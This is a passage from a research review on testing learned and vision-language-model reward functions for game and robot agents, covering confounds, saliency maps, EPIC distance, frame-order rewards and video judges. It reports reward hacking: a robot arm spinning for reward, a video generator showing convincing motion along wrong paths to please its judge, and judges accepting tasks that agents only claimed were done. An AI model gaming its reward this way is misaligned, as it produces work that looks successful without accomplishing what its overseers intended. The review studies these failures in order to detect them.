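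These agents had learned from a reward calculated from the game's own record, so an appearance confound in the reward cannot explain their failures. They had learned to act on images with a particular look, and they chose the wrong actions when that look changed. An agent trained on an image-based reward could fail in the same way even if that reward tracked game value perfectly. When the agent and the scorer use the same screen images, a drop in performance after the artwork changes is therefore weak evidence of a confounded reward.

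Training on more varied art may make the policy less brittle, but results differ between tasks. In the platform game, agents that trained with three background images did just as well with a new one. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) cuts photographs into tiles for agents to put back in order and bases the reward on each tile's distance from its correct place. Agents that had mastered their training photographs could not solve the puzzle with new ones, even after training on a larger collection.

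A bad reward can also go unnoticed when the policy is robust to new art. Suppose the militia in the earlier example were more colourful than the knights, and the agent read the units' names instead of looking at them. A reward for distinct colours would teach it to field militia. If the developers later redrew every sprite, the agent would still field militia and lose just as often, so a test of visual robustness would show no change. To expose the confound, the experimenter has to train a new agent with the redrawn sprites in the scorer's frames and see whether it chooses differently.

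## Tests of learned reward models on recorded frames

A researcher can test a reward model without an agent by running recorded frames through it, altering some of them and checking how the scores change. This is faster than training a new agent after every change to the artwork, and it rules out the agent as the cause of a poor result.

### How a reward network learns from labels

Some reward networks learn from labelled frames. Each frame x comes with a number y, such as 1 if the player has just scored and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average of

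(r(x) − y)²

Other reward models learn from preferences between clips. The network scores every frame, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the two clips' total scores into the probability that an annotator prefers each one. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the annotator's choice. If the clips score 2 and 1, the first has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose it and 1.31 if not. Nobody labels the individual frames, so the network can learn to score frames higher for anything that appears more often in preferred clips.

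Researchers usually test the network on held-out data, set aside before training. This test detects memorisation, but it doesn't detect reliance on a confound if the held-out frames come from the same source as the training frames. Suppose a flag goes up over every fort that the player captures. A network that detects flags and one that detects captured forts will score every recorded frame the same, so they will have the same accuracy. Even if the flag were misleading in 2 per cent of comparisons, the flag network could score 98 per cent, and a researcher might attribute the remaining errors to careless annotators. To tell the networks apart, the researcher needs frames that show a flag without a captured fort, or a captured fort without a flag.

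### Saliency maps and hand-made frames

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell looked for such shortcuts in networks trained to predict a game's true reward. The training frames came from expert play and the labels came from the game, so annotator mistakes could not explain what the networks learned.

The researchers used saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that affect a network's output. A gradient map shows how sensitive the reward is to a slight change in each pixel. An occlusion map shows how much the reward changes when one region at a time is blurred. Blurring suits Atari games, where a relevant object usually covers a block of pixels. The researchers used the maps to form hypotheses about what a network was using, then tested them with handmade counterfactual frames showing situations that might never arise in play.

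Their first game was a small grid in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block. The network received the frames before and after each move. It should have needed both, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives, but the gradient was large only in the second frame. The researchers guessed that the network gave a reward of 1 whenever no goal was visible. When they deleted the goal, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal, it gave about 0 to an agent that had just reached one of them.

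Agents trained with this mistaken rule still played well, even in a version of the game with two goals. Michaud and colleagues point out that the rule would fail badly if the game contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

### The score display in *Seaquest*

In the Atari game *Breakout*, the fitted network mostly responded to the ball. In *Seaquest*, it responded most consistently to the score display, because the game updates the score in the same frame as the reward and the network only has to detect a change in the digits. *Breakout* updates the displayed score one step too late for the network to use it.

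The researchers then removed the display from the frames. The *Breakout* network's output did not change, while the *Seaquest* network's became much noisier. They also trained agents for 10 million steps on the true reward and on the fitted one, which had always learned with the display present:

| Game | True return, trained on true reward | True return, trained on fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
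| *Breakout*, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| *Seaquest*, score shown | 1,746 | 712 |
| *Seaquest*, score removed | 934 | 540 |

The *Seaquest* agents trained on the fitted reward lost 24 per cent of their return when the display disappeared, while agents trained on the true reward lost 47 per cent. The true reward did not depend on the display, so the second group must have been affected by the change in their own view or by chance differences between runs. The table has no error bars, so readers can't tell which. The 24 per cent loss is therefore not clear evidence that the shortcut harmed the first group. The *Breakout* results show a different problem. The reward network relied on the ball, as it should, but its agents still achieved only 39 per cent of the return that the true reward produced.

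A working score display shows exactly what the true reward counts, so it isn't misleading while it is visible. Problems arise when a reward model is fitted to frames with a visible score and then used where the score is hidden. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the display before testing any reward-learning method on Atari games.

### What a saliency map leaves out

A saliency map shows which region of a frame a network is sensitive to, but not which property of that region matters. A bright patch over a knight could mean that the network recognises knights or that it counts their colours. Telling which would require an art swap.

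The maps also don't distinguish changes in output that affect the agent's behavior from those that don't. Doubling every reward would change the output greatly but leave the best policy the same, while a slight change that reverses the order of the two best options could ruin the agent's play. This is why the grid network could look badly flawed with two goals and still train good agents.

*ProgressFlip* (2026) compares attention maps, which show how much a network draws on each part of an image, from several robot reward models given the same frame of a robot pouring a drink. But the map for ProgressFlip's own model comes from a stage before the model combines the image with the instruction and earlier frames, so a strong response to the glass at that stage may not affect the reward.

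### Accurate preferences, poor agents

Agents trained on a reward model can behave very poorly even when the model predicts held-out preferences accurately. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* using three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person and scratching an itch. The reward networks received measurements, such as positions and speeds, instead of pictures. Some of these measurements were distractors, which had no effect on the true reward. In the reaching task, the distractors were the arm's joint angles, its rotation speeds and the target's coordinates.

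The researchers recorded an expert agent while replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. They used the true reward to choose the better recording in each of 52,326 pairs, and tested the fitted networks on 1,770 pairs from separate recordings.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
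| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, these agents scored higher on the learned reward than agents trained on the true reward did, so they had not simply failed to learn. In the reaching task, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4. The arm had learned to fold up and spin. Fast rotation was associated with slightly higher reward in the recordings, and the agent spun far faster than anything recorded. Performance in this task improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed distractors.

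Removing irrelevant measurements did not help the feeding robot, because its confound was in a relevant one. Most recordings brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the person's face and behind the head. Buildings in a base-building game pose the same problem. They matter to the game, so a designer can't delete them from the picture, but a learned reward can still assign them the wrong value.

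Missing information did more damage. When the reward network could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4 per cent of the time. An agent with the same restricted view but the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time. A reward computed from a game's screen is similarly limited whenever the screen doesn't show something that affects the result.

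### Ripples, yellow keys and a proposed remedy

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds with deliberate confounds. In three, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If a recorded agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, the recording ends with calm water, so a network may learn to reward calm water. In another, the agent must fetch a key, and most keys in the training levels are yellow. In the remaining two, the goal is usually in the same place during training.

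The proposed remedy, IMPEC, chooses which recordings a person should compare by estimating how much each new one would reduce the network's uncertainty. The person compares each chosen recording with others in a ranked list to find its place. The ranking then supplies labels for pairs the person never compared. For example, ranking 32 recordings takes at most 129 comparisons and gives labels for all 496 pairs.

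IMPEC raised the average return from 12.9 to 18.1 in the simplest ripple task and from 8.7 to 17.7 in one that added lava. Much of the gain came from the network settling on the wrong goal in fewer runs. In the key task, the return rose only from 10.6 to 11.5. Each average covers five runs, and Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The method also cannot show that calm water is irrelevant if the agent never stops away from the goal in the recordings being ranked.

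### Altered frames and natural contrasts in 2026

More recent reward models learn from large collections of robot video, and many build on vision-language models. Researchers often test them by checking whether later frames of a successful demonstration score higher. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object that any score that rises with time would pass this test.

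The same objection applies to a test in *RARM* (2026), which added glare, a green tint and a black box to the frames of one successful robot run. The model's progress estimates stayed close to a steadily rising line. This is good evidence that the alterations did not disrupt the estimates, but a model that tracked only elapsed time would have done equally well. A test on a failed run with similar alterations would also have been useful.

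Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, paired two kinds of alteration. Changing the lighting or camera angle should leave the reward alone, while putting the frames in the wrong order should lower it. A model that gave every frame the same score would pass the first test and fail the second. The researchers compared their own model, DiTaR, with three others on expert videos from MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot tasks:

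| Reward model | Size of reward change, heavy lighting change | Reward change, segments shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | 19.4% | −28.9% |
| ReWiND | 30.1% | −15.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 39.3% | +0.5% |
| VIPER | 49.7% | −9.3% |

DiTaR tries to separate the parts of a video that relate to the instruction from the rest. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to text rewards that favour long or flattering answers. When Li and colleagues added each model's reward to the tasks' own sparse reward, agents succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time with DiTaR, 65.2 with ReWiND, 39.9 with VIPER and 13.1 with Diffusion Reward. With the sparse reward alone, they succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time. Diffusion Reward was more robust than VIPER to the new lighting but trained much worse agents, so resistance to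 visual changes alone was a poor guide to how well a reward trained agents.

These percentages should be interpreted with caution. If brighter lighting added the same amount to every frame's reward, the average could change a lot without changing the best policy in fixed-length episodes. DiTaR rewards changes in a score over time, so a constant shift cancels out. Its drop on shuffled videos may partly reflect jerky, unnatural motion rather than lost progress.

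Unaltered recordings can also expose errors. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a vision-language model designed for robots, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was still holding an object above the towel, but only 2 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

Liang and colleagues turned such cases into a benchmark of 1,117 real robot videos and tested 27 evaluators on it. The benchmark's contrasts include a robot that makes the right wiping motion without removing the stain, and one that carefully puts an object in the wrong place. The best evaluators picked the most complete attempt at a task from its final score in at least three-quarters of cases.

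The evaluators were much worse at noticing when a robot's progress fell. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest accuracy, 86.5 per cent, at judging whether progress had risen or fallen between two frames, but it detected only 35.5 per cent of the falls. The published figures imply that about 90 per cent of the changes were rises, so a program that always answered "rising" would have been more accurate than any of the evaluators.

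General-purpose models detected dropped objects more readily than objects put in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because a drop looks like a setback, while a neat placement looks like progress unless the model checks the instruction. Most of the evaluators that compared pairs of frames still reported progress when the camera view showed nothing of the task.

A game would allow cleaner tests of this kind. Its renderer can draw the same saved state with two different sets of sprites, so any difference between the reward model's two scores must come from the sprites.

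### EPIC distance

Saliency maps and altered frames can show that a reward has changed, but not whether the change matters to an agent. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures the distance between two rewards, such as a learned one and the true one, and ignores some of the differences that don't matter to an agent.

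The first step removes any potential-based shaping. For a move from state s to s′ by action a, it replaces the reward R with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, and E is the average over them. If a designer shapes R with a potential, the extra terms cancel. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of moves, and converts it into a distance:

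D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance. In a three-by-three grid, the distance was 0 between a reward given only at the goal and a shaped version that gave rewards along the way, even though the two looked quite different.

EPIC is simpler to calculate when a reward depends only on the new frame, as many image-based rewards do. Its adjustment then only subtracts the average reward, which does not affect the correlation. In a goal task, someone can label each frame 1 if it shows the goal reached and 0 if not, then correlate the labels with the model's scores. Rocamonde and colleagues used EPIC this way with CLIP rewards.

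The result depends on which frames are in the sample. Suppose a hero has to reach a castle door, and a model scores frames at the door 0.9 and ordinary frames 0.1. If the sample contains only these two types, the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. Suppose the castle also has a mural of a door, and the model scores frames of the hero in front of it 1.0. With equal numbers of all three types, the correlation drops to 0.41 and the distance rises to 0.54. The model is the same, but only the second sample shows that an agent would get the highest score by standing in front of the mural.

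Gleave and colleagues designed a similarly misleading reward, called Mirage, for a maze. It matched the true reward except near a distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on moves by a random agent and 0.00005 on moves by an expert, because neither went near that spot often. The distance was 0.397 on moves by a mixture of the two, which travelled further. Agents trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

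The choice of samples can reverse a comparison between two learned rewards. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, on the recordings used to fit the networks, a network trained on noisy preferences seemed closer to the true reward (a distance of 0.136) than one trained on clean preferences (0.165). On states that agents visited during later training, the clean network was closer, at 0.130 compared with 0.164 for the noisy one.

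Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose, but the limit is

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward and K depends on how much more often the trained agents make a move than the sample includes it. If the sample leaves out a move that they make, no finite K will do. Even with good coverage, a discount factor of 0.99 multiplies K‖R‖D by 1,600, so the guarantee is very loose.

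Later work found further problems. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the random pairings in the first step include moves that never occur in training, for which a learned reward may be inaccurate. This affects rewards that compare two frames more than rewards for a single frame. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound, so a small distance does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses samples that contain few of the possible moves.

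### Errors that wait for an agent

Testing a reward model on recorded frames takes little computing and can catch a shortcut that someone already suspects, for example by deleting a score display or swapping two sprites. A rough EPIC estimate for one simple task took Gleave and colleagues 17 seconds. Cases like the spinning arm are harder to catch because the reward is wrong in states that nobody thought to record.

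A reward can work for one agent and fail for another. In the maze, Gleave and colleagues tested a method that trains a reward and an agent together. That agent's return was −5.4, close to the best, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward averaged −27.3. The researchers suggest that the reward was reasonable along the first agent's route but not where an untrained agent explores.

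Tien and colleagues tried to keep new agents close to the recordings by penalising behaviour that a second network could tell apart from the recorded behaviour. The agents did even worse, apparently because they learned to exploit the penalty as well. Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with a similar type of penalty, so success seems to depend on the details of the penalty.

How accurate a reward needs to be also depends on its use. Liang and colleagues found that the RoboReward model was good at identifying completed robot runs, but its score stayed the same for about three-quarters of the changes in progress. That may be enough to filter recordings, but an agent trained on the scores would get little guidance and would be rewarded for exploiting their errors. They cite CriticHack, a test that trains agents against a fixed learned reward, where training could increase both successful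 runs and wrong-object failures, so a researcher who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement and missed the added failures.

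## Vision-language models as scorers of play, compared with the game's own record

The game's own record covers any new situations an agent gets into during training, unlike a set of recorded frames. Researchers can therefore train an agent on a vision-language model's scores alone and check its play against that record.

### A reward for putting frames in order

Maksyuta and colleagues train their model to put shuffled frames of expert play back in order. They keep the first frame of each clip in place as a starting point. The model describes each of the other frames and ranks it, with higher ranks for later frames. The reward is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranks and the true order, or −1 if the answer contains the wrong number of ranks.

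The researchers then freeze the model and use it to score an agent. Every 15 steps, the model ranks the agent's 15 most recent frames twice, shuffled differently each time, and the agent receives the average of the two correlations as its reward. The agent receives no reward on other steps and never receives one from the game.

If there are no ties, the Spearman correlation for n frames is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

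where d is the difference between a frame's predicted rank and its true place. For five frames this becomes ρ = 1 − Σd²/20. Suppose a hero has to reach a castle door, and the model ranks five frames by how close the hero is to it:

| What happens | Ranks, listed in true order | Σd² | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero walks steadily to the door | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, but the model confuses two pairs of frames | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
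| Hero approaches the door, then turns back | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 26 | −0.3 |
| Hero walks steadily away | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 40 | −1 |

The correlation does not depend on how far the hero moves. It is 1 whether the hero crosses the whole courtyard or moves forward five pixels. This makes the reward easy to reuse across games, since a model's raw progress scores may have a different scale in each one.

It also gives the agent a reason to delay finishing the level. If the episode ends when the level is finished, an agent that takes 15 steps earns a single reward of at most 1, while one that takes 60 steps can earn four such rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99, the slow solution is worth up to 2.8 at the start of the episode and the fast one up to 0.9. The experiments limited episodes to 64 steps, which also limited how much an agent could gain by delaying.

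### What shuffling hides

If the frames were given in order, the model could output 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 without using the images and always be right. The agent would then receive a reward of 1 for every window of play, even if the hero stood still. Shuffling the frames prevents this because the model has to infer their order from the images.

The frames may also contain shortcuts. A model trained on frames with a visible clock could learn to read it, and an agent could then earn the full reward by waiting. Such a model would do very well on recorded play, like the *Seaquest* network that read the score display. Maksyuta and colleagues cropped the GameBoy frames from 360 to 330 pixels high to avoid cues such as completion time and remaining lives.

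Cropping does not remove clues inside the level. If the expert always passes through a forest before reaching a castle, the model can sort the frames by their scenery. Scenery order is a fair measure of progress in a game that scrolls in one direction, but in a game with free movement it would reward an agent for reaching whichever place the expert happened to visit last. A sky that darkens over time would also reveal the order of the frames, even if the player did nothing.

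As a simple control, an experimenter could render the same saved game state many times, changing only the clock or the sky, and ask the model to rank the images. If the correlation between its ranking and the time shown is close to 1, the model can earn its training reward without judging progress.

### From one level to another

Maksyuta and colleagues trained a separate scorer on each of the first eight levels of *Catrap*, a GameBoy puzzle game, and tested each scorer on every level. A scorer's correlation with the true order was between 0.66 and 0.91 on the level it was trained on. On other levels it fell as low as −0.12, no better than the untrained model, whose correlations were between −0.10 and 0.04.

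The scorers transferred unevenly between levels. Every scorer reached at least 0.57 on level 1, which the researchers attribute to that level's simplicity. The scorer trained on level 1 reached 0.64 on level 4 but −0.12 on level 3. The rules of *Catrap* are the same on every level, so a scorer that had learned what counts as progress should have transferred better. These scorers had probably learned something about how particular routes look. Level 3 may also be hard to judge, since the scorer trained on it was the least accurate of the eight and its training kept swinging between gains and losses.

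More varied footage helped somewhat. A scorer trained on 70 YouTube playthroughs of GameBoy games reached between 0.18 and 0.75 on the eight levels.

These correlations come from videos of people who completed the level, so they show little about how a scorer treats failure. In one example, a scorer trained on another level gave 0.66 to a run on level 3 in which the character walked into a dead end. A well-trained scorer gave an appropriately low score of −0.04 to a *Catrap* character who moved back and forth without making progress. A scorer trained on a level from a different game gave only 0.15 to clear progress in the platform game *Kirby*. The researchers attribute this to the unfamiliar game and its moving background. Freezing the background in the scorer's frames would separate those two causes.

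Dead ends are a problem for any scorer that looks for visible progress. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects puzzle games in which a legal move can look like progress yet make the level unsolvable, with no warning on the screen. In a bolt-removal game, a human player reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts. In a nut-sorting game, the same player typically made five moves on a lost board before undoing them or restarting. A program that searches through the possible moves can prove that a board is lost, but a model trained to order frames from successful play has no examples of lost boards to learn from. In the bolt game, the board accurately shows how many bolts are out, but that number is a poor measure of the position's value.

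### Success in the game

Maksyuta and colleagues trained agents on three *Catrap* levels and on the opening of *Kirby*, up to the first boss. They compared their reward with several others, using the game's record to count successes:

| Reward | *Catrap* level 2 | *Catrap* level 4 | *Catrap* level 6 | *Kirby* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame order, trained scorer | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Frame order, untrained scorer | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
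| Rank2Reward | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.13 | not tested |
| VLM-RM | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Oracle | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Rank2Reward also learns from the order of video frames but does not use a vision-language model. VLM-RM is the CLIP reward that needed added textures in MountainCar. The oracle gives a reward only when the game registers that the agent has finished the level. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

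The frame-order reward did better than the oracle on all three *Catrap* levels, probably because the oracle's reward is sparse. On *Kirby*, the oracle did better. Agents learned that task from the game's own record 40 per cent of the time, but the frame-order reward rarely got them to the boss. The oracle's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

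The agent's design also affected success. With a single reward for the order of frames across the whole episode, a small neural network had a success rate of 1.00 on both level 2 and level 4, while a vision-language model acting as the agent had rates of 0.33 and 0.00.

A more direct check is whether the reward and the success rate rise together during training. For the frame-order reward, their correlation was 0.76 on level 2, 0.87 on level 4, 0.42 on level 6 and 0.13 on *Kirby*. These figures probably overstate how well the reward tracks success, because each comes from the most successful run. Even in that run, the *Kirby* reward was a poor guide to whether the agent was getting through the level.

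The reward can also rise steadily while the success rate does not. This happened in one experiment when the researchers shortened each episode to a single scoring window, which was too short to complete the task. When they let each new episode begin where the best previous one had stopped, the agents started to finish the level. The agents had learned from the reward to move in a useful direction, but a researcher who watched only the reward would have thought the task was nearly solved.

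### Scorers trained on sofas and robot arms

Maksyuta and colleagues also trained scorers on videos that had nothing to do with the games. One set showed people assembling sofas, and another showed simulated robot arms opening doors and pressing buttons. The success rates, averaged over three runs, were:

| Scorer's training videos | *Catrap* level 2 | *Catrap* level 4 | *Catrap* level 6 | *Kirby* |
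|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full *Catrap* playthrough | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Other GameBoy games | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Robot arms | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Sofa assembly | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The researchers present this as evidence that the method generalises, and for practical purposes it is. A scorer that works on unseen games saves a lot of effort. But the result also weakens the case that the scorer understands the game. If sofa videos are enough for a perfect result on level 2, then success on that level is no evidence that a scorer has learned anything about *Catrap*.

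One rule that would transfer from sofas to puzzles is to rank frames by how much they differ from the starting frame. A half-built sofa looks less like a pile of parts than a quarter-built one does. On an easy level, an agent rewarded for continuing to change the picture might well reach the exit. The rule would be less useful on levels 4 and 6, which require the player to back out of dead ends. On those levels, the sofa scorer's agents did no better than those trained on the oracle.

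The rule is only a guess, and the robot videos don't fit it well. They also show steady change, but the scorer trained on them did far better on level 4 than the sofa scorer. The underlying vision-language model may already have been able to recognize progress in a game, in which case the videos only trained it to express that progress as a ranking. Clean robot footage might do this better than home videos of furniture. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since each figure comes from three runs.

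Training a scorer on videos in which nothing is achieved, such as a pattern that slowly changes colour, would help distinguish these explanations. If agents rewarded by this scorer also solved level 2, the level would require little more than sustained visual change. Swapping the *Catrap* sprites in the scorer's frames would test whether it recognises the objects.

### Reward for going round in circles

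Another test by Maksyuta and colleagues fits the idea that scorers respond to change. They edited expert videos so that the action ran forwards, backwards, then forwards again before reaching the goal. The repeated part made no overall progress. The videos showed a robot opening a door and a ball moving through a simple maze, both tasks that the scorers had trained on.

The researchers cut the videos into windows of different lengths and added up the reward. With one-second windows, the total kept rising throughout the repeated part. With three- to five-second windows, it levelled off or fell. With longer windows, the reward was close to zero because forward and backward movement cancelled out. With every window length, the total rose sharply at the end, when the goal was reached.

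A scorer that judged progress correctly would have given negative rewards to the reversed segments, even in short windows. The fixed starting frame may explain why this did not happen. Suppose the hero from the earlier example begins at the door and walks away. Ranking the frames by closeness to the door gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and a reward of −1, while ranking them by difference from the starting frame gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a reward of 1. A scorer that ranked by difference would therefore treat movement in either direction as progress in a short window. A longer window would often include the turn, after which the frames start to resemble the first one again, so the ranking would no longer match the true order.

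An agent could exploit this by pacing back and forth if each leg lasted about as long as the window. Maksyuta and colleagues chose an intermediate length for all their experiments. On *Catrap* level 2, agents succeeded every time with windows of 15 or 25 frames and 73 per cent of the time with windows of five. The right length presumably depends on the game. In a strategy game, an agent might build and demolish the same barracks over several minutes, and detecting this would require a far longer window.

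### Labels compared with a car's position and speed

The *Catrap* record shows only whether the agent finished. Schmid and Frosio had a more detailed record for the racing game *Trackmania*, because a plug-in gave them the car's true position and speed. They had a vision-language model answer three questions about footage of human driving: whether the car was in the middle of the road, moving forward or hitting a barrier. They trained an agent to imitate the driving and to estimate these answers itself. They used the plug-in's data only to check the results.

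The agent's estimates of when the car moved forward had an F1 score of 96 per cent. F1 combines the share of reported events that really happened with the share of real events that were reported. The agent's score is only slightly above the 93 per cent that always answering yes would give, because the car moved forward 87 per cent of the time.

For barrier hits, F1 was only 26 per cent when the researchers told the agent to avoid the middle of the road and 13 per cent when they told it to stay there. In the second case, it recognised just 8 per cent of the hits. Its overall accuracy was still 91 per cent because the car was hitting a barrier only 9 per cent of the time, so a program that always answered no would have been just as accurate.

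Schmid and Frosio suggest that the sampling was too coarse. A hit may last only a few frames, but the model labelled only every sixth frame, and sparks from an impact may disappear when the picture shrinks to 128 pixels across. The comparison measured only the agent's estimates, so the errors could have come from the model's labels or from the agent that learned from them. The record may also have included some near misses, because it counted a hit whenever the car came within a set distance of the track's edge.

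The labels influenced the agent's driving. It spent 43 per cent of the time in the middle of the road when told to stay there and 37 per cent when told to avoid it. But an agent that imitated the human drivers without using the labels spent 45 per cent of its time there, and it hit the barriers less often than the first agent did under either instruction.

### Checks on the program and judgements from video

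Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence directly in *SWE-Game*. In their benchmark, coding agents (language models that write software) build or repair games. Some of the resulting games look right but do not work. For example, a platform game may display spikes correctly but let the player walk through them unharmed.

The researchers' executable checks run the game and read its internal state. Each submitted game must identify its player, its hazards and where it stores values such as health. A test program can then move the player onto spikes and check that health drops or the player returns to an earlier point. For longer routes, the program also runs the game with no key presses. If the game still reaches the goal, the route earns no credit, even though the victory screen appears.

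To find out how reliable these checks were, people labelled 1,200 behaviours in 100 of the games, 452 of them correct and 748 defective. The researchers compared those labels with the executable checks and with the verdicts of a vision-language model that judged video:

| | Executable checks | Video judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviours accepted | 90.93% | 81.41% |
| Defects detected | 94.25% | 75.40% |
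| Balanced accuracy | 92.59% | about 78.41% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two rows. The executable checks missed 43 defects, while the video judge missed about 184.

Vision-language models did better when the question was about appearance. A model scored the visuals of 200 gameplay clips using a written list of criteria for each game, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.829 with human ratings. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, that a judge's agreement with people about attractive screenshots does not automatically carry over to game mechanics. They point out that an animation can look successful without changing the player's inventory. The game can also update its state correctly while the screen suggests that the action failed.

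The gap between the two methods may be smaller for finished games. Coding agents produced many games whose artwork and rules did not match, whereas spikes in a commercial game usually do harm the player. An executable check also needs access to the program, which researchers often lack when they turn to image-based rewards. The checks can also be wrong, and they rejected 41 behaviours that people had judged correct.

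### When a verdict becomes a reward

An accuracy of 78 per cent could be good enough for training if the errors are random, because random errors average out over thousands of episodes. For example, if a judge gets 6 per cent of its verdicts wrong at random, an agent that always wins earns 0.94 on average and one that always loses earns 0.06, so winning is still clearly better.

Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose a judge accepts 80 per cent of real wins and 25 per cent of failures, roughly the video judge's acceptance rates. An agent that wins 60 per cent of its matches earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.58. If the judge accepts 95 per cent of one kind of failure, such as a defeat surrounded by colourful explosions, an agent that always fails this way earns 0.95, more than the 0.80 it would earn by winning every match.

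*Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening with a model that generates videos of a maze being solved. When a vision-language model judged the videos, the generator learned to show smooth, purposeful movement along wrong paths, and the judge gave these videos high scores. The researchers then replaced the judge with a program that tracked the moving object and compared its path with the correct one. After the generator was trained on this reward, its share of exactly correct solutions rose from 33.3 to 61.1 per cent on ordinary mazes and from 65.3 to 94.4 per cent on three-dimensional ones, but fell from 56.9 to 47.9 per cent on irregular mazes.

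Both rewards came from pictures, so using pixels was not the problem alone. The tracking program extracted a specific fact from the video and checked it against a known solution, while the judge responded to how convincing the movement looked. The new reward also needed a penalty for changing the maze, because the generator could otherwise remove walls in the way. An agent in an ordinary game cannot redraw the level, but it can choose what the camera shows.

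Robotics provides an even simpler example of a reward for movement. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 to score each frame of a video for the task "unfolding the shirt", although the robot was folding it. The model wrote a short program that scored each frame by how much its pixels differed on average from the previous frame's. In a game, that formula would reward an agent for shaking the camera. This is a single example, but they also found more broadly that models tend to assume success when they know the intended task. To counter this, they have a model describe the video without being told the goal, then score the description against an explicit standard of success. They argue that ranking shuffled frames also favours success, because it compares the frames with one another rather than with the finished task.

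A judge's individual verdicts can be unstable even when its overall accuracy is steady. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of whether an agent had completed a task on a computer or phone. Changing which screenshots a judge received altered overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point but reversed 5 to 7 per cent of individual verdicts. Running the same judge twice on the same input, with some randomness in its answers, reversed 6 to 9 per cent, so much of this instability may be noise. The judges' main fault, a systematic one, was accepting incomplete tasks as finished, often after the agent had written that the task was done. This accounted for about two-thirds of their errors.

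Luo and colleagues recommend checking an agent or program trained against one judge with tests that the judge did not see, independent checks on the game engine, and human review. Some new environments make the engine checks easy. In *Game2Player* (2026), a vision-language model plays from screenshots, but the functions that measure its progress and success read only the game's state. In one mining task, progress increases with each delivery of iron, and success requires buying a drill. A researcher could train an agent in such a game on an image-based reward and use these functions to find exactly where the reward differs from measured progress or success, before trying the same reward in a game whose record is hidden.

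## Reports from training runs

Few games come with functions that measure progress, so researchers often discover a faulty reward by watching the agent play and noticing that it has stopped making progress.

### Flowers in *Pokémon Red*

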